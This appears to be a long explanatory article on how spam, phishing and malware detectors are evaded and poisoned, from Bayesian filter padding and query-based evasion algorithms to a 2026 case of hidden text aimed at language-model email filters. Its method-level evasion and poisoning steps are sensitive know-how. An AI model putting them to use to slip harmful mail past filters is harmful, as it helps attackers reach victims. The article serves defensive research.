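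Learning from data did not by itself make a filter better than hand-written rules. Pantel and Lin published a similar filter in 1998 that caught 92% of spam, about the same as a good rule-based filter, but its false positive rate of 1.16% was more than twice as high. Graham thought it did poorly mainly because it ignored the headers. Pantel and Lin also trained it on only 160 spam messages and 466 others, and did nothing to favour wanted mail.

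### Adding innocent words

A spammer can lower a message's spam score by removing words that indicate spam or adding words that indicate wanted mail. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reports that disguising words had backfired. In his filter, the odds that a word indicated spam were about 65 to 1 for "Viagra", because he also received legitimate mail about spam, and about 5,000 to 1 for "V1agra". A new misspelling helps the spammer only until users have reported it a few times.

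Adding words is more promising. The mortgage message has a total of +3.0, so three more words like "tonight" would bring it to zero and get it through. Random strings work less well. Graham gave words the filter hadn't seen a spam probability of 0.4, or −0.18 in log-odds. Only fifteen words count and the message already has four, so at most eleven random strings can count. They lower the total to 1.1, and the filter still blocks the message. Passages from books and news articles didn't work much better on Graham's filter, because they didn't resemble his mail either.

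The spammer therefore has to find out which words are typical of the recipient's mail. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the statistical filter POPFile that he had presented at a conference in 2004:

- Adding random words, with no information about which messages arrived. This failed, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the messages.
- Adding random words and a remote image, which reported back to the sender when a message got through. He used these reports to train a second filter, and after 10,000 messages to one user he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

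Graham-Cumming called the successful attack impractical, and users could prevent it by turning off remote images. At Graham's price, sending 10,000 messages would have cost only 2 dollars, but the spammer would have learned how to reach only one mailbox. Someone with different correspondents would have had a different filter, so the spammer might have had to start again. This was Graham's main argument for giving each user a separate filter.

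Other tests had mixed results. According to Graham-Cumming, Wittel and Wu found in 2004 that adding 100 random words, or just 50 common English ones, got spam past the filter SpamBayes, but neither worked against another filter, CRM-114. Critics replied that the test messages had very few headers, which most statistical filters rely on heavily. Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that random and common words didn't help spam get past a filter of Graham's general type, but that words more typical of wanted mail did. Researchers were also starting to calculate how a spammer could evade a filter with the least effort.

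Large email services had less protection because spammers could test messages on their own accounts. At Hotmail, some new techniques worked well on old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their introduction. Filters trained on recent spam also did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. Hotmail responded by asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to each label one message they had received, and it retrained its filters on the labels. Blosser and Josephsen (2004) noted in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* that statistical filters had already lost some of their popularity because people thought them vulnerable to attack.

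### Poisoning the filter through its training

Spam padded with ordinary words can also poison a filter if users report it, because the filter then counts those words as evidence of spam when they appear in wanted mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested this in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were actually wanted mail rose from 16% to 33%. They suggested ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, since an attacker can easily guess them.

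Graham-Cumming tried to poison a filter in the opposite direction, to let more spam through. The attack exploits the division in step 3 of Graham's method. In the earlier example, "mortgage" occurred 300 times in 4,000 spam messages, a rate of 7.5%. If an attacker sends 36,000 more spam messages that each contain only one random word, and the filter trains on them all, the rate falls to 0.75%. The log-odds of "mortgage" then drop by one point, from +1.7 to +0.7. Every other word in the message also drops by one point, so the message's total falls from +3.0 to −1.0 and it passes.

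In his experiment the effect was much weaker. The filter used self-training, meaning it retrained on every message using its own classification as the label. Without an attack it caught 99.80% of 3,417 spam messages. He then added up to 100 one-word messages for each real spam message, with headers from real spam, so the filter always classified them as spam and trained on them. With 341,700 of these, the catch rate fell to about 97%, and 101 real spam messages got through. At Graham's price this would have cost 68 dollars, or 68 cents per delivered message, more than 3,000 times the usual cost of sending one. The defender could also stop the attack by turning off self-training or by regularly deleting rare words from the filter's records.

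Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning is real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. He cited Lowd and Meek's finding that retraining stopped all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data was itself poisoned. He advised retraining regularly and making sure that spammers get no feedback. Denying them feedback is difficult for a service that lets anyone open an account.

### Disguised letters and hidden text since 2023

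Spammers still disguise letters, and a filter with a fixed vocabulary treats each new misspelling as an unknown word, at least until it is retrained. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) describes RETVec, a replacement for the part of Gmail's spam filter that converts text into numbers for the classifier. RETVec works from characters and needs no word list. Google's researchers also trained it on altered text so that models built on it would tolerate misspellings. It accepts any language and any character, including look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters.

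Google reports that RETVec raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the baseline, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%. Improving both error rates at once is unusual, but Google gave only relative changes, so it is unclear how much spam still got through. RETVec's handling of misspellings also helps less against padding, because the words spammers add are spelled correctly.

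Padding has returned in phishing, fraudulent mail that tries to get passwords or money from its recipients. In May 2026, *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, by Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security, described phishing messages with long passages of innocent text that recipients couldn't see. One contained text from an Adidas newsletter in size-zero letters. Another contained part of a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The passages were apparently meant to make filters based on language models classify the messages as harmless.

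Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, which usually means hidden instructions meant to make a language model act against its user. Like the innocent words that spammers added in 2003, these passages were evidence for the wrong conclusion, not instructions.

Sublime's product caught both messages from signs such as suspicious links, urgent language and a first-time sender. Its language-model analyst also identified the novel as an attempt at evasion. Wescott told the trade publication IT Brew that the company had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work". He could still imagine it working, and advised companies to use language models as only one layer of detection.

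Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* also reports widespread use of hidden text in malicious email. The OECD's July incident entry, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), reports that, according to the security company Barracuda, more than a million such messages had bypassed both traditional and AI-based filters. The entry's summary is AI-generated and gives no success rate. Sublime's experience doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can easily count the messages its filter blocks but may never hear about the ones it lets through.

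The entry also says that attackers use language models to run these campaigns on a larger scale. In 2003 Graham thought the one strategy likely to beat his filter was rewriting spam in more neutral language. He expected few spammers to bother, because they would have to do it by hand, and he thought automating it "would take AI".

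## Models of the contest, 2004 to 2016: what an attacker who knows the filter can do

Starting in 2004, researchers calculated the easiest way to get spam past a statistical filter, and the filter designer's best response. Their models greatly simplify real attackers' behaviour, but they give exact answers to questions that experience with spam had left open, such as how much it helps an attacker to see a filter's weights instead of only its verdicts.

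### A game between spammer and designer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game. A designer chooses a filter, a spammer chooses how to alter each message, and both receive a payoff that depends on the result. In their experiments the payoffs were:

| Result | Designer's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter blocks spam | +1 | 0 |
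| Filter passes spam | −1 | +20 |
| Filter passes a legitimate message | +1 | 0 |
| Filter blocks a legitimate message | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The model also penalizes the spammer for every change to a message, because changes make the advertisement less effective. It can include the resources the designer uses to measure features too, but email requires almost none.

The filter adds up log-odds as Graham's does, a method called naive Bayes, and the designer's payoffs determine the threshold. Blocking a message is worthwhile if the odds that it is spam are greater than

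(1 + penalty for blocking a legitimate message) ÷ (1 + 1),

which is 5.5 to 1 for a penalty of 10 and about 500 to 1 for a penalty of 1,000.

The spammer starts with the message they would most like to send. Suppose its score is above the threshold by an amount called the gap. Each possible change *i* lowers the score by Δᵢ and costs the spammer *w*ᵢ. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest total cost *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … for which

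Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≥ gap,

and makes them only if they cost less than getting through is worth.

For example, suppose a message scores 3.2 above the threshold, each innocent word added lowers the score by 1.1 at a cost of 1, and getting through is worth 20. Two words lower the score by only 2.2, but three lower it by 3.3, so the spammer adds three for a net gain of 17. If the message were 25 above the threshold, it would need 23 words, which would cost more than getting through is worth, so the spammer wouldn't disguise it.

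The calculation is harder when changes differ in both cost and effect, because the number of combinations grows very quickly. Dalvi and colleagues made it manageable by rounding the scores. Their program took less than 5 milliseconds per message when every word cost the same, and about half a second when longer words cost more.

### The designer's best reply

A designer who knows how the spammer calculates can work backwards. For each incoming message *x*′, the new filter finds every original spam message that the spammer would have turned into *x*′. It then adds up their probabilities:

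P(*x*′ | spam) = sum of P(*x* | spam) over every original *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′.

This replaces the old estimate of how likely a spammer is to send *x*′. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

In the example, the disguised message scores 0.1 below the threshold, and removing any one of the three added words would put it 1.0 above. This is typical when the spammer adds only the words they need. An ordinary message usually scores so far below the threshold that removing one word would still leave it below. The new filter can therefore block the disguised message without blocking much legitimate mail.

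The same reasoning makes the new filter more lenient with messages above the threshold. This spammer would never send a message that scores 3.2 above it, because three words would have got it through. The new filter therefore treats the message as somebody else's and passes it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the same list. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the results were:

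| Spammer's method | Plain filter: spam missed | Plain filter: legitimate mail blocked | New filter: spam missed | New filter: legitimate mail blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No changes | 94 | 2 | not tested | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Adding twenty words to each spam message got all of them past the plain filter. The new filter missed 93, about as many as the plain filter had missed before the spammer changed anything. Replacing words with synonyms hurt the plain filter less, but the new filter also recovered less of the loss.

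These results depend on strong assumptions. Both players know each other's payoffs, and the spammer knows every weight in the plain filter. The spammer also expects to face the plain filter, and the designer knows this. The figure of 93 therefore measures how well the new filter does when the designer has predicted the attack exactly.

Small departures from the predicted behaviour can defeat the new filter. Suppose the spammer in the example adds a fourth word, so the message scores 1.2 below the threshold. Removing any one word would still leave it 0.1 below, so the spammer in the model would never have added the fourth. The new filter therefore doesn't recognise the disguise and passes the message. The extra word reduces the spammer's gain of 17 by only 1. A lazy spammer who changes nothing also gets through, because the new filter treats undisguised spam as legitimate mail whenever a disguise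 would have been worthwhile. The designer could also run the plain filter to catch lazy spammers, but would then lose the reduction in false positives. Dalvi and colleagues list imprecise knowledge and multiple adversaries among the problems they left open.

### Why repeated play did not settle

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with the spammer adding words. In each round, the spammer used the current filter's verdicts to train a copy of it, then planned the next attack against the copy. The designer again calculated the best reply. The designer's filter always did much better than a plain one, but its payoff kept alternating between two values.

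The reason is that a word's score depends on what spammers did in the previous round. Suppose "syntax" is a strong sign of legitimate mail on the linguistics list:

1. The spammer adds "syntax" to every message.
2. A filter trained on these messages finds "syntax" in most of the spam and stops counting it as innocent, so the spammer switches to "dialect".
3. "Syntax" disappears from spam, so the next filter counts it as innocent again.
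4. The spammer goes back to "syntax".

Each filter learned only from the latest round. Keeping some spam from earlier rounds in the training data might have dampened the cycle, because filters would have treated "syntax" as a sign of spam for longer, but Dalvi and colleagues did not test this.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists if every alteration of a message is either impossible or reduces the attacker's payoff by the same amount. They left the question open for more realistic assumptions, and noted that finding an equilibrium would generally take far too much computation. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages, and because a filter can block or pass each one, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, a number with 309 digits.

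### Evading a filter with yes-or-no answers

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker knows roughly which features the filter uses, such as the presence of particular words. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to see which arrive. The attacker looks for a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the one the attacker most wants to send, rather than trying to reconstruct the filter.

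Their results concern linear filters, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. This includes naive Bayes. If the features can vary continuously, the attacker needs to change only the one with the greatest effect per unit of cost, and can find it as follows:

1. Change the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict changes. The last feature changed must affect the score.
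2. Adjust that feature until the message is almost exactly at the threshold.
3. From there, change each of the other features until the verdict changes. The smaller the necessary change, the larger the feature's weight.

Each adjustment repeatedly halves a range, so it reaches high precision in few tests. The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer can't adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek's spammer instead starts with all the changes that turn the spam into the passing message. They undo every change that turns out to be unnecessary, then try to replace any two of the remaining changes with a single new one. They repeat this until nothing more works. For example, suppose the spam is 3.2 above the threshold and the spammer starts by adding six words:

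| Added words | Reduction in score (unknown to the spammer) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tonight, homework, agenda, Thursday, regards, also | 1.1 + 1.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.6 | Passed |
| tonight, homework, agenda, Thursday | 3.3 | Passed |
| tonight, homework, agenda | 2.8 | Blocked |
| tonight, homework, grandma | 1.1 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 3.3 | Passed |

The spammer ends up with three words, as many as the spammer in Dalvi's game needed with full knowledge of the weights.

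If every change counts equally, this method never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the spammer has seven changes left, but three others would have been enough. None of the seven is unnecessary, so any six of them reduce the score by less than the gap. Those six make three pairs, at least one of which reduces the score by less than a third of the gap. The best of the three alternatives reduces it by at least a third of the gap. The spammer can therefore replace the pair with that single change, so the search isn't over. Lowd and Meek's proof also covers cases where the two sets of changes overlap.

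The spammer can do all this while knowing very little about the filter, so a filter that is very hard to reconstruct can still be easy to evade. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, a different way of fitting the weights. The spammer could use 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training data, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination. The medians were:

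| Filter | Word list | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Test messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

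Even in the worst run, the spammer needed 50% more changes than the minimum. At Graham's price of $200 per million messages, 261,000 tests would have cost about $52, and 9,000 tests less than $2. An account that received 261,000 similar messages would probably attract attention, but spammers could spread the tests over many accounts. In a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek suggest running the tests in parallel.

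The table leaves out the runs in which the spammer couldn't find any word that changed the verdict, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. The filters were unusually strict. Each blocked 10% of the test messages that users had labelled legitimate, although some of those labels were probably wrong.

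The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it gave large weights to more words, so a spammer needed fewer changes. Limiting the weight of any single word, as Graham did, should therefore make a spammer change more of the message.

Simple handwritten rules can be even easier to work out. If a rule blocks messages that contain a particular combination of features, an attacker can start with a blocked message and change one feature at a time. With *n* features, *n* tests reveal the entire rule. The same number reveals a deny-list if the attacker starts with a message that passes. With 1,000 candidate words, an attacker can find the complete list in 1,000 tests, while finding one good disguise against the learned filters takes at least 9,000 in a typical run. An allow-list can be much harder to search. In Lowd and Meek's example, a filter passes only two messages, and an attacker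 who has one can find the other only by luck or by trying every possibility.

### A limit on learned signatures

Attackers can also make a rule hard to learn. From about 2003, researchers built systems that automatically generated signatures for computer worms by comparing malicious network traffic with normal traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) wrote that these systems were highly successful against attackers who didn't adapt, because every copy of a worm sent nearly identical data. Once these systems were widely used, worm writers would have a reason to vary the data.

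*Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) calculates how much a worm writer can mislead a program that learns attack signatures. The paper assumes that the correct signature is a combination of *n* byte patterns that the attack needs to work. The attacker adds decoys so that each real pattern is one of *r* candidates that look equally plausible to the program, which leaves *r*ⁿ possible signatures. The program classifies one sample at a time and learns the correct label after each, so the attacker can mislead it only by choosing the samples.

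They proved that the attacker can force any deterministic program, meaning one without random choices, to make at least *n* log₂ *r* mistakes, where *n* is the number of patterns and *r* is the number of candidates for each. Suppose there is a single pattern with eight candidates. The attacker sends a sample that contains four of them. If the program classifies it as malicious, the real pattern can be among the other four, and if it classifies it as harmless, the real pattern can be among the four in the sample. The program is wrong either way and has only halved the number of candidates. The attacker can do this three times, since log₂ 8 = 3, and can repeat it for each of the *n* patterns. A program that guesses at random will be right half the time, which halves the bound.

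The number of mistakes rises sharply if the defender can't accept both kinds of error:

| What the defender requires | Mistakes an attacker can force | With *n* = 2, *r* = 8 | With *n* = 10, *r* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few mistakes of either kind | *n* log *r* | 6 | about 100 |
| The same, with random guessing | ½ *n* log *r* | 3 | about 50 |
| No false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) missed attacks | 14 | 9,990 |
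| No missed attacks | *r*ⁿ − 1 false positives | 63 | about 10³⁰ |

To avoid all false positives, the program has to treat every candidate as necessary and block only samples that contain them all. The attacker can then leave out one decoy at a time, so each missed attack rules out a single candidate. If the program must instead catch every attack, it has to block everything that matches any possible signature, and each false positive may rule out only one of the *r*ⁿ combinations. This is a serious problem where attacks are rare, because a filter can then tolerate few false positives.

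The mistakes eventually stop because the real signature stays the same while the program learns. The Winnow algorithm makes at most *n*(log *r* + log *n*) mistakes, which is about 133 in the larger example. But Venkataraman and colleagues point out that if the attacker can also change the real signature, the program may never stop making mistakes.

The attacker's advantage shrinks when attacks look very different from normal traffic. For deterministic programs that learn linear rules, the lower bound on mistakes falls from about 100 to about 10. This assumes that no more than half of the real signature's patterns ever appear together in normal traffic, and that the program only has to classify attacks and regularly occurring traffic correctly. Worms that need unusual byte patterns are therefore the most promising targets for automatic signatures.

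The proof covers programs that learn from sample properties that an attacker can manipulate. It doesn't apply to an analyst who takes a worm apart and finds which bytes it needs to break into a computer. The analyst will usually take longer than a program, but decoys don't mislead someone who can see that the worm works without them.

### When reacting is almost as good as planning

Filter designers who update their rules after each attack can seem always to be responding too late. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied how much this delay hurts a defender. They modeled how a company's head of security should divide a fixed budget, but a filter team dividing its time between text, images and links faces a similar choice.

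The model represents a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving on to a database. When the defender spends money on a step, that step becomes more expensive for the attacker. In each round, the defender divides a budget among the steps, and the attacker sees the division before choosing a path. The defender finds out which steps the attacker used only after the attack. The defender doesn't know what the attacker is after, and may not know that a step exists until the attacker uses it.

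Barth and colleagues' defender responds to each attack by increasing the weight of the steps it used, then divides the budget in proportion to the weights. For example, suppose a filter team knows of three routes and each attack doubles the weight of its route:

| Latest attack | Text | Images | Links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Links | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Links | 17% | 17% | 67% |
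| Images | 14% | 29% | 57% |

After the attack through images, the team puts more effort into images but keeps most of its effort on links. A team that moved all its effort to the most recently attacked route would leave the others undefended, and an attacker could exploit this by alternating between routes.

Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance and chooses the best fixed division of the budget. They prove that the attacker's average profit is higher against the reactive defender by at most

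*B* √(log *E* ÷ 2*T*) + *B*(log *E* + *s*) ÷ *T*,

where *B* is the budget, *E* the number of possible steps, *T* the number of attacks so far, and *s* a constant that depends on how hard the steps are to defend. With 100 steps and *s* = 1, this is 21% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.6% after 10,000. They prove a similar result for the attacker's return on each dollar spent, but the guarantee can take much longer to apply. For 100 steps, only one of them directly accessible from outside and equally hard to defend, their formula requires about 47,000 attacks before the return is certain to be within 10% of its value under the best fixed plan. A large email service receives that many spam messages very quickly, but a company will never experience that many serious break-ins.

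The result requires that the defender survive every attack, since a company destroyed by an attack can't learn from it. The defender must also see what attackers did and be able to move money or staff without much loss. The comparison is with a fixed plan, or with one that changes only a set number of times. A planner who could predict every attack and adjust each time might do much better.

Reacting can even be better than planning if the planner misjudges the attacker. Suppose a system has ten equally accessible targets and only one contains anything valuable. A planner who doesn't know which target is valuable has to defend all ten equally, so attacking the valuable one takes a tenth of the effort it would take under the best plan. A reactive defender soon learns which target attackers choose. Barth and colleagues advise defenders to consider all past attacks but give older ones exponentially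 less weight.

### Why a defender might choose the threshold at random

Dalvi and colleagues had left open what an equilibrium between attacker and filter would look like. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found the equilibria of a simpler game. In most cases, the defender has to choose the filter's rule at random.

In their game an attack *v* earns the attacker a reward *R*(*v*), whether or not the defender detects it, and detection costs the attacker a fixed amount *c*. If the defender detects *v* with probability π(*v*), the attacker earns on average

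*R*(*v*) − *c* × π(*v*).

The defender gains whatever the attacker loses but also loses from false alarms. Suppose a social network checks its accounts every evening and closes those that seem to belong to spammers. One account in five belongs to a spammer. A spammer who sends 100, 200 or 300 messages gains 1, 2 or 3, and loses 4 if the network closes the account. The network loses 4 when it closes a normal user's account. Among normal users, 80% send 100 messages, 15% send 200 and 5% send 300.

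No fixed threshold is stable here. If the network closes every account that sends 300 messages, spammers send 200 and never get caught. If it lowers the threshold to 200, spammers send 100. The network then closes the accounts of 20% of normal users without catching any spammers, so it has a reason to raise the threshold again, and spammers have a reason to send more.

In equilibrium, the network uses a threshold of 200 on a quarter of evenings, chosen at random, and a threshold of 300 on another quarter. On the remaining half it closes no accounts:

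| Messages sent | Chance of detection | Spammer's average profit | Share of spammers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 200 | 25% | 2 − 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 60% |
| 300 | 50% | 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 | 20% |

Every option earns a spammer the same amount, so no spammer can gain by switching. A fixed threshold of 200 would also limit spammers to a profit of 1, but it would close the accounts of 20% of normal users, while the random thresholds close only 6.25%. Among spammers who send more than 100 messages, three times as many send 200 as 300, the same ratio as among normal users. Dritsoula and colleagues prove more generally that, in equilibrium, attackers imitate the distribution of normal behaviour, but only over the most rewarding options.

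They also prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the attacker's reward. With ten possible attacks, this leaves 11 classifiers to choose from instead of 1,024. Such a threshold may differ from the rule a standard learning method would produce, because standard methods ignore what an attack is worth to the attacker.

Random thresholds also protect the defender without depending on a secret rule. Spammers can know all the probabilities and still not know which threshold the network will use next, much as an attacker can know how a cipher works but not its key (Kerckhoffs's principle). But random thresholds work only if detection is a serious loss to the spammer. A spammer who can open new accounts for free can keep trying until one survives.

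The assumption that attackers keep their reward when detected does not fit ordinary spam filters, since nobody reads a message the filter blocked. Dritsoula and colleagues say this, and suggest fake news and malicious apps as better examples because both can do harm before anyone detects them. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, call the assumption unreasonable for bank fraud and let the attacker's reward depend on detection. They also let the defender be unsure what the attacker wants. The equilibrium still requires random choices, and the defender can learn a nearly optimal rule from labelled data.

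### The case for and against learned rules

Training a filter on data doesn't make it hard to evade. The plain filter in Dalvi's experiment was a learned detector, and it missed every spam message once the spammer knew its weights. The filter that recovered used the same kind of training data, but its designer had added a correct model of what the spammer would do. A person writing rules by hand can use such knowledge too, for instance by basing a rule on a feature the attacker can't easily change.

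A learned filter makes attackers work harder if they can see only its verdicts. Attackers needed thousands of test messages against Lowd and Meek's filters, and a defender who notices such messages may be able to close the accounts sending them. Barth and colleagues' result adds a reason to let a program update the rule. When attacks are frequent and each does little harm, small automatic adjustments can work nearly as well as the best fixed plan without anyone predicting what attackers want. People could make the same adjustments by hand, but probably not after every attack on a large email service.

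Automatic updates also let attackers influence the rule. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, attacked the spam filter SpamBayes through its training data. By controlling 1% of the training messages, he could make the filter block so much legitimate mail that it became unusable. A more targeted attack stopped victims from receiving a particular message 90% of the time. Graham-Cumming had found poisoning impractical two years earlier, but he was trying to get spam through. Making a filter block wanted mail seems much easier, and could be worthwhile for an attacker who wants users to turn the filter off.

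These models count rounds, tests or mistakes, so they can't predict how many days a newly trained filter will last. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful tomorrow if the filter's owner retrained it often, but they left the question to future work.

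## Malware, platform abuse and web attacks since 2010: how fast detectors go out of date

A detector can go out of date within a day or over several years, depending on what attackers gain by getting past it and how easily they can change their attacks. In the models of the 2000s, researchers counted rounds and test messages. Since about 2010, companies that run filters and researchers with malware samples labelled by date have been able to measure how long detectors last in hours, months and years.

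### Facebook's race against growing attacks

In March 2011 Facebook's filters checked 25 billion user actions a day, and 650,000 a second at peak. Stein and colleagues describe one phishing campaign that these filters had to stop. The attackers started with a few accounts and sent messages that linked to a fake login page. Some recipients entered their passwords, and the attackers used those people's accounts to send more messages. Facebook detected the campaign in its eighth hour. The number of messages fell as Facebook improved its response and returned the accounts to their owners.

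An attack that spreads through the accounts it steals grows exponentially. If the number of stolen accounts doubles every hour, a campaign is 64 times its original size after six hours and 256 times after eight. Stein and colleagues therefore cared less about accuracy than most classifier designers do, and preferred a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Attackers also keep changing their messages, so the examples used to train a more accurate classifier may be out of date before it is ready. And while engineers refine a classifier for one attack, they aren't working on the others.

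Facebook put much of its engineering into shortening the detection step of the cycle. At first, engineers who wanted a classifier to measure something new had to write, review and test code, then install it on thousands of machines. They replaced this process with a small programming language that let analysts define new features and rules and load them while the system was running. Simple counts, such as how often users had posted a web address in the past hour, were available to the classifiers within 15 milliseconds. Other statistics took 5 to 10 seconds. Statistics that combined a whole day's data, such as the number of different people who had posted an address, could be a day old, but attackers found it harder to adapt to them.

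Facebook also tried to lengthen the steps it controlled. When it suspected an account of phishing, it hid the account's messages from the intended victims but still showed them to the sender. Spammers who tested messages on their own Hotmail accounts learned at once whether the filter had blocked them, but a blocked message on Facebook looked delivered, at least until the attacker checked from another account or noticed that no passwords were coming in.

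Facebook preferred features that were hard to change, so that attackers would struggle to find an altered attack that worked. Some years before 2011, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered the text, they inserted punctuation, markup and images. Facebook then began to detect phishing from users' spam reports, the disguises themselves and the internet addresses from which people logged in. Attackers could easily reword a message, but to log in from a plausible address they had to use botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers.

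In other cases, though, internet addresses stopped being useful for detection. Malware on a victim's own computer sends messages from the victim's usual address, so the address can't distinguish them from the victim's own messages. Facebook had the most success against malware with users' spam reports. Attackers tried to manipulate those too, so the team limited how many reports counted and gave more weight to reliable reporters.

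Chain letters were easier to stop because the people forwarding them were mostly ordinary users who weren't trying to evade anything. A program that recognised near-copies of known letters worked well, since a signature can keep working for a long time if nobody has a reason to change what it matches.

Stein and colleagues are Facebook employees describing their own system, and they don't report how long a typical classifier stayed useful or how it compared with handwritten rules. The difficulty they describe persisted, and a later Facebook paper, *Deep Entity Classification*, lists features that withstand manipulation, enough labelled examples and the ability to check billions of accounts among the main requirements for detecting abusive accounts.

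### Respelled tags on Instagram

Instagram used a deny-list to ban some of the tags people used to share posts that encouraged eating disorders, and users respelled the tags. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech named their 2016 study of this after one respelling, "#thyghgapp". According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), the result was "more content to view and engage with". Posts under the respelled tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the larger community of people with eating disorders.

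The comparison doesn't establish that banning words "makes it worse", the claim in the title of Georgia Tech's release. The people who took the trouble to respell a tag may already have been the most unwell, and some may have had reasons other than the ban for respelling it. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied more than two million Instagram posts from the same community and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They point out that communities also use distinctive language to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders, so part of the change might have happened without a ban. That part would be ordinary concept drift, not adversarial drift.

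Moderators can extend the list to cover some respellings. An eight-letter tag without double letters has 434 variants that differ from it by one added, removed or replaced letter, and a program can list them all. "Thyghgapp" differs from "thighgap" by two letters, and at that distance there are tens of thousands of variants, some of which may be harmless words. But a tag is useful only if other people can find it, so moderators can find the popular respellings the same way users do. Spammers don't have this problem, since each of their disguises has to work only once.

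Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected them links to support organisations. The search box could also suggest terms related to recovery. Users would then have less reason to respell tags, and Instagram would still know which ones they were using.

### Why shuffled tests overstate accuracy

By the late 2010s, researchers had published detectors for malicious Android apps that seemed close to perfect. They usually reported an F₁ score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. The score is

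F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and one with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.48 scores about 0.59. Some Android detectors scored up to 0.99.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that unrealistic tests had inflated these scores. The usual method was to shuffle all the apps, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat for each part. Malware comes in families of close variants. If a family first appeared in November 2016, shuffling puts about nine tenths of its members into the training data, and the detector easily recognises the rest. A detector trained in 2014 and used in 2016 has no members of that family in its training data.

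Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test:

1. Every app in the training data is older than every app in the test data.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period date from the same months. If the malware is older, a detector can score well by recognising old apps, for instance because they don't use newer Android functions.
3. The test data contain a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers used about 10%.

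They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 12,735 were malicious, and tested two well-known detectors. Drebin gives a weight to each of a large number of features, such as the permissions an app requests, and adds them up. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. With 10% malware in both the training and the test data, the F₁ scores were:

| Division of the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
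| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
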